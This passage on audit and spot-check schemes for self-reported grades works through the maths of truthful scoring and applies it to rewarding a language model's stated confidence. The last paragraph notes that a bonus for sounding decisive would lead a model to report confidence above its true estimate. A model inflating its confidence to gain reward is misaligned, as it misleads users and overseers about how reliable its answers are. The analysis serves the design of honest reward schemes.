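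Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, relaxed the condition that checks be independent of the students' reports. In a model with two possible grades, they found that making the chance of a check depend on the grade a student gives reduces the teaching assistants' work. Under the best scheme, a grade that an assistant has already given sometimes goes unused, because using every such grade would require more checks overall.

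### Auditing people who want a high grade

Audits are harder to design when the people reporting want to look good. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students who want high grades report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can retest a few students. The teacher wants honesty to be each student's best strategy, grades close to true ability, no penalties for honest students and few retests.

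If a retest reveals a student's ability exactly, a simple scheme gives the best possible trade-off between these aims. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, anyone who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 without a retest. A student who reports 0.8 has a 37.5% chance of being retested and gets 0 if the result doesn't match. Someone who falsely reports 0.8 therefore averages 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, which is no more than they could get by reporting 0.5. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, a scheme like this could retest only 20% of students and raise grades above true ability by less than 0.05 on average.

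This scheme fails when retests are noisy, because an honest student may do worse than usual on the day and lose the grade as if they had lied. Checking a model's confidence always has this problem, because the gold label for a single claim is 1 or 0 and can never match a report of 80%.

Scoring only the retested students doesn't work either. Suppose the teacher retests 10% of students at random and grades them by the proper rule 2qs − q², where q is the reported grade and s is the retest result. Everyone else gets the grade they reported. A student of ability t then averages 0.1 × (2qt − q²) + 0.9q, which keeps rising until q = 1, so everyone claims a perfect score. Meir and colleagues prove that under these two grading rules, even with a fixed bonus, honesty is the best strategy only if the teacher retests everyone.

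Their repair makes the scoring rule hold on average over the chance of a retest. In its simplest form, a student who reports q faces a retest with probability q, gets 2s − ¾ if retested and ¼ + q otherwise. The average is

q(2t − ¾) + (1 − q)(¼ + q) = ¼ + t² − (q − t)²,

which is highest at q = t. Apart from the ¼, this is the average reward under RLCR. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher has to retest half of the students. A tenth as many retests would require rewards about a hundred times as large: ¼ + 20s − 100 after a retest and ¼ + 10q without one.

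Basing a language model's reward only on audited claims can work because the reward for an unaudited claim is the same whatever confidence the model reports. If a developer also added a bonus of 0.1q for sounding decisive, the model would get the highest expected reward by reporting a confidence 5 percentage points above p, even with perfect audits.
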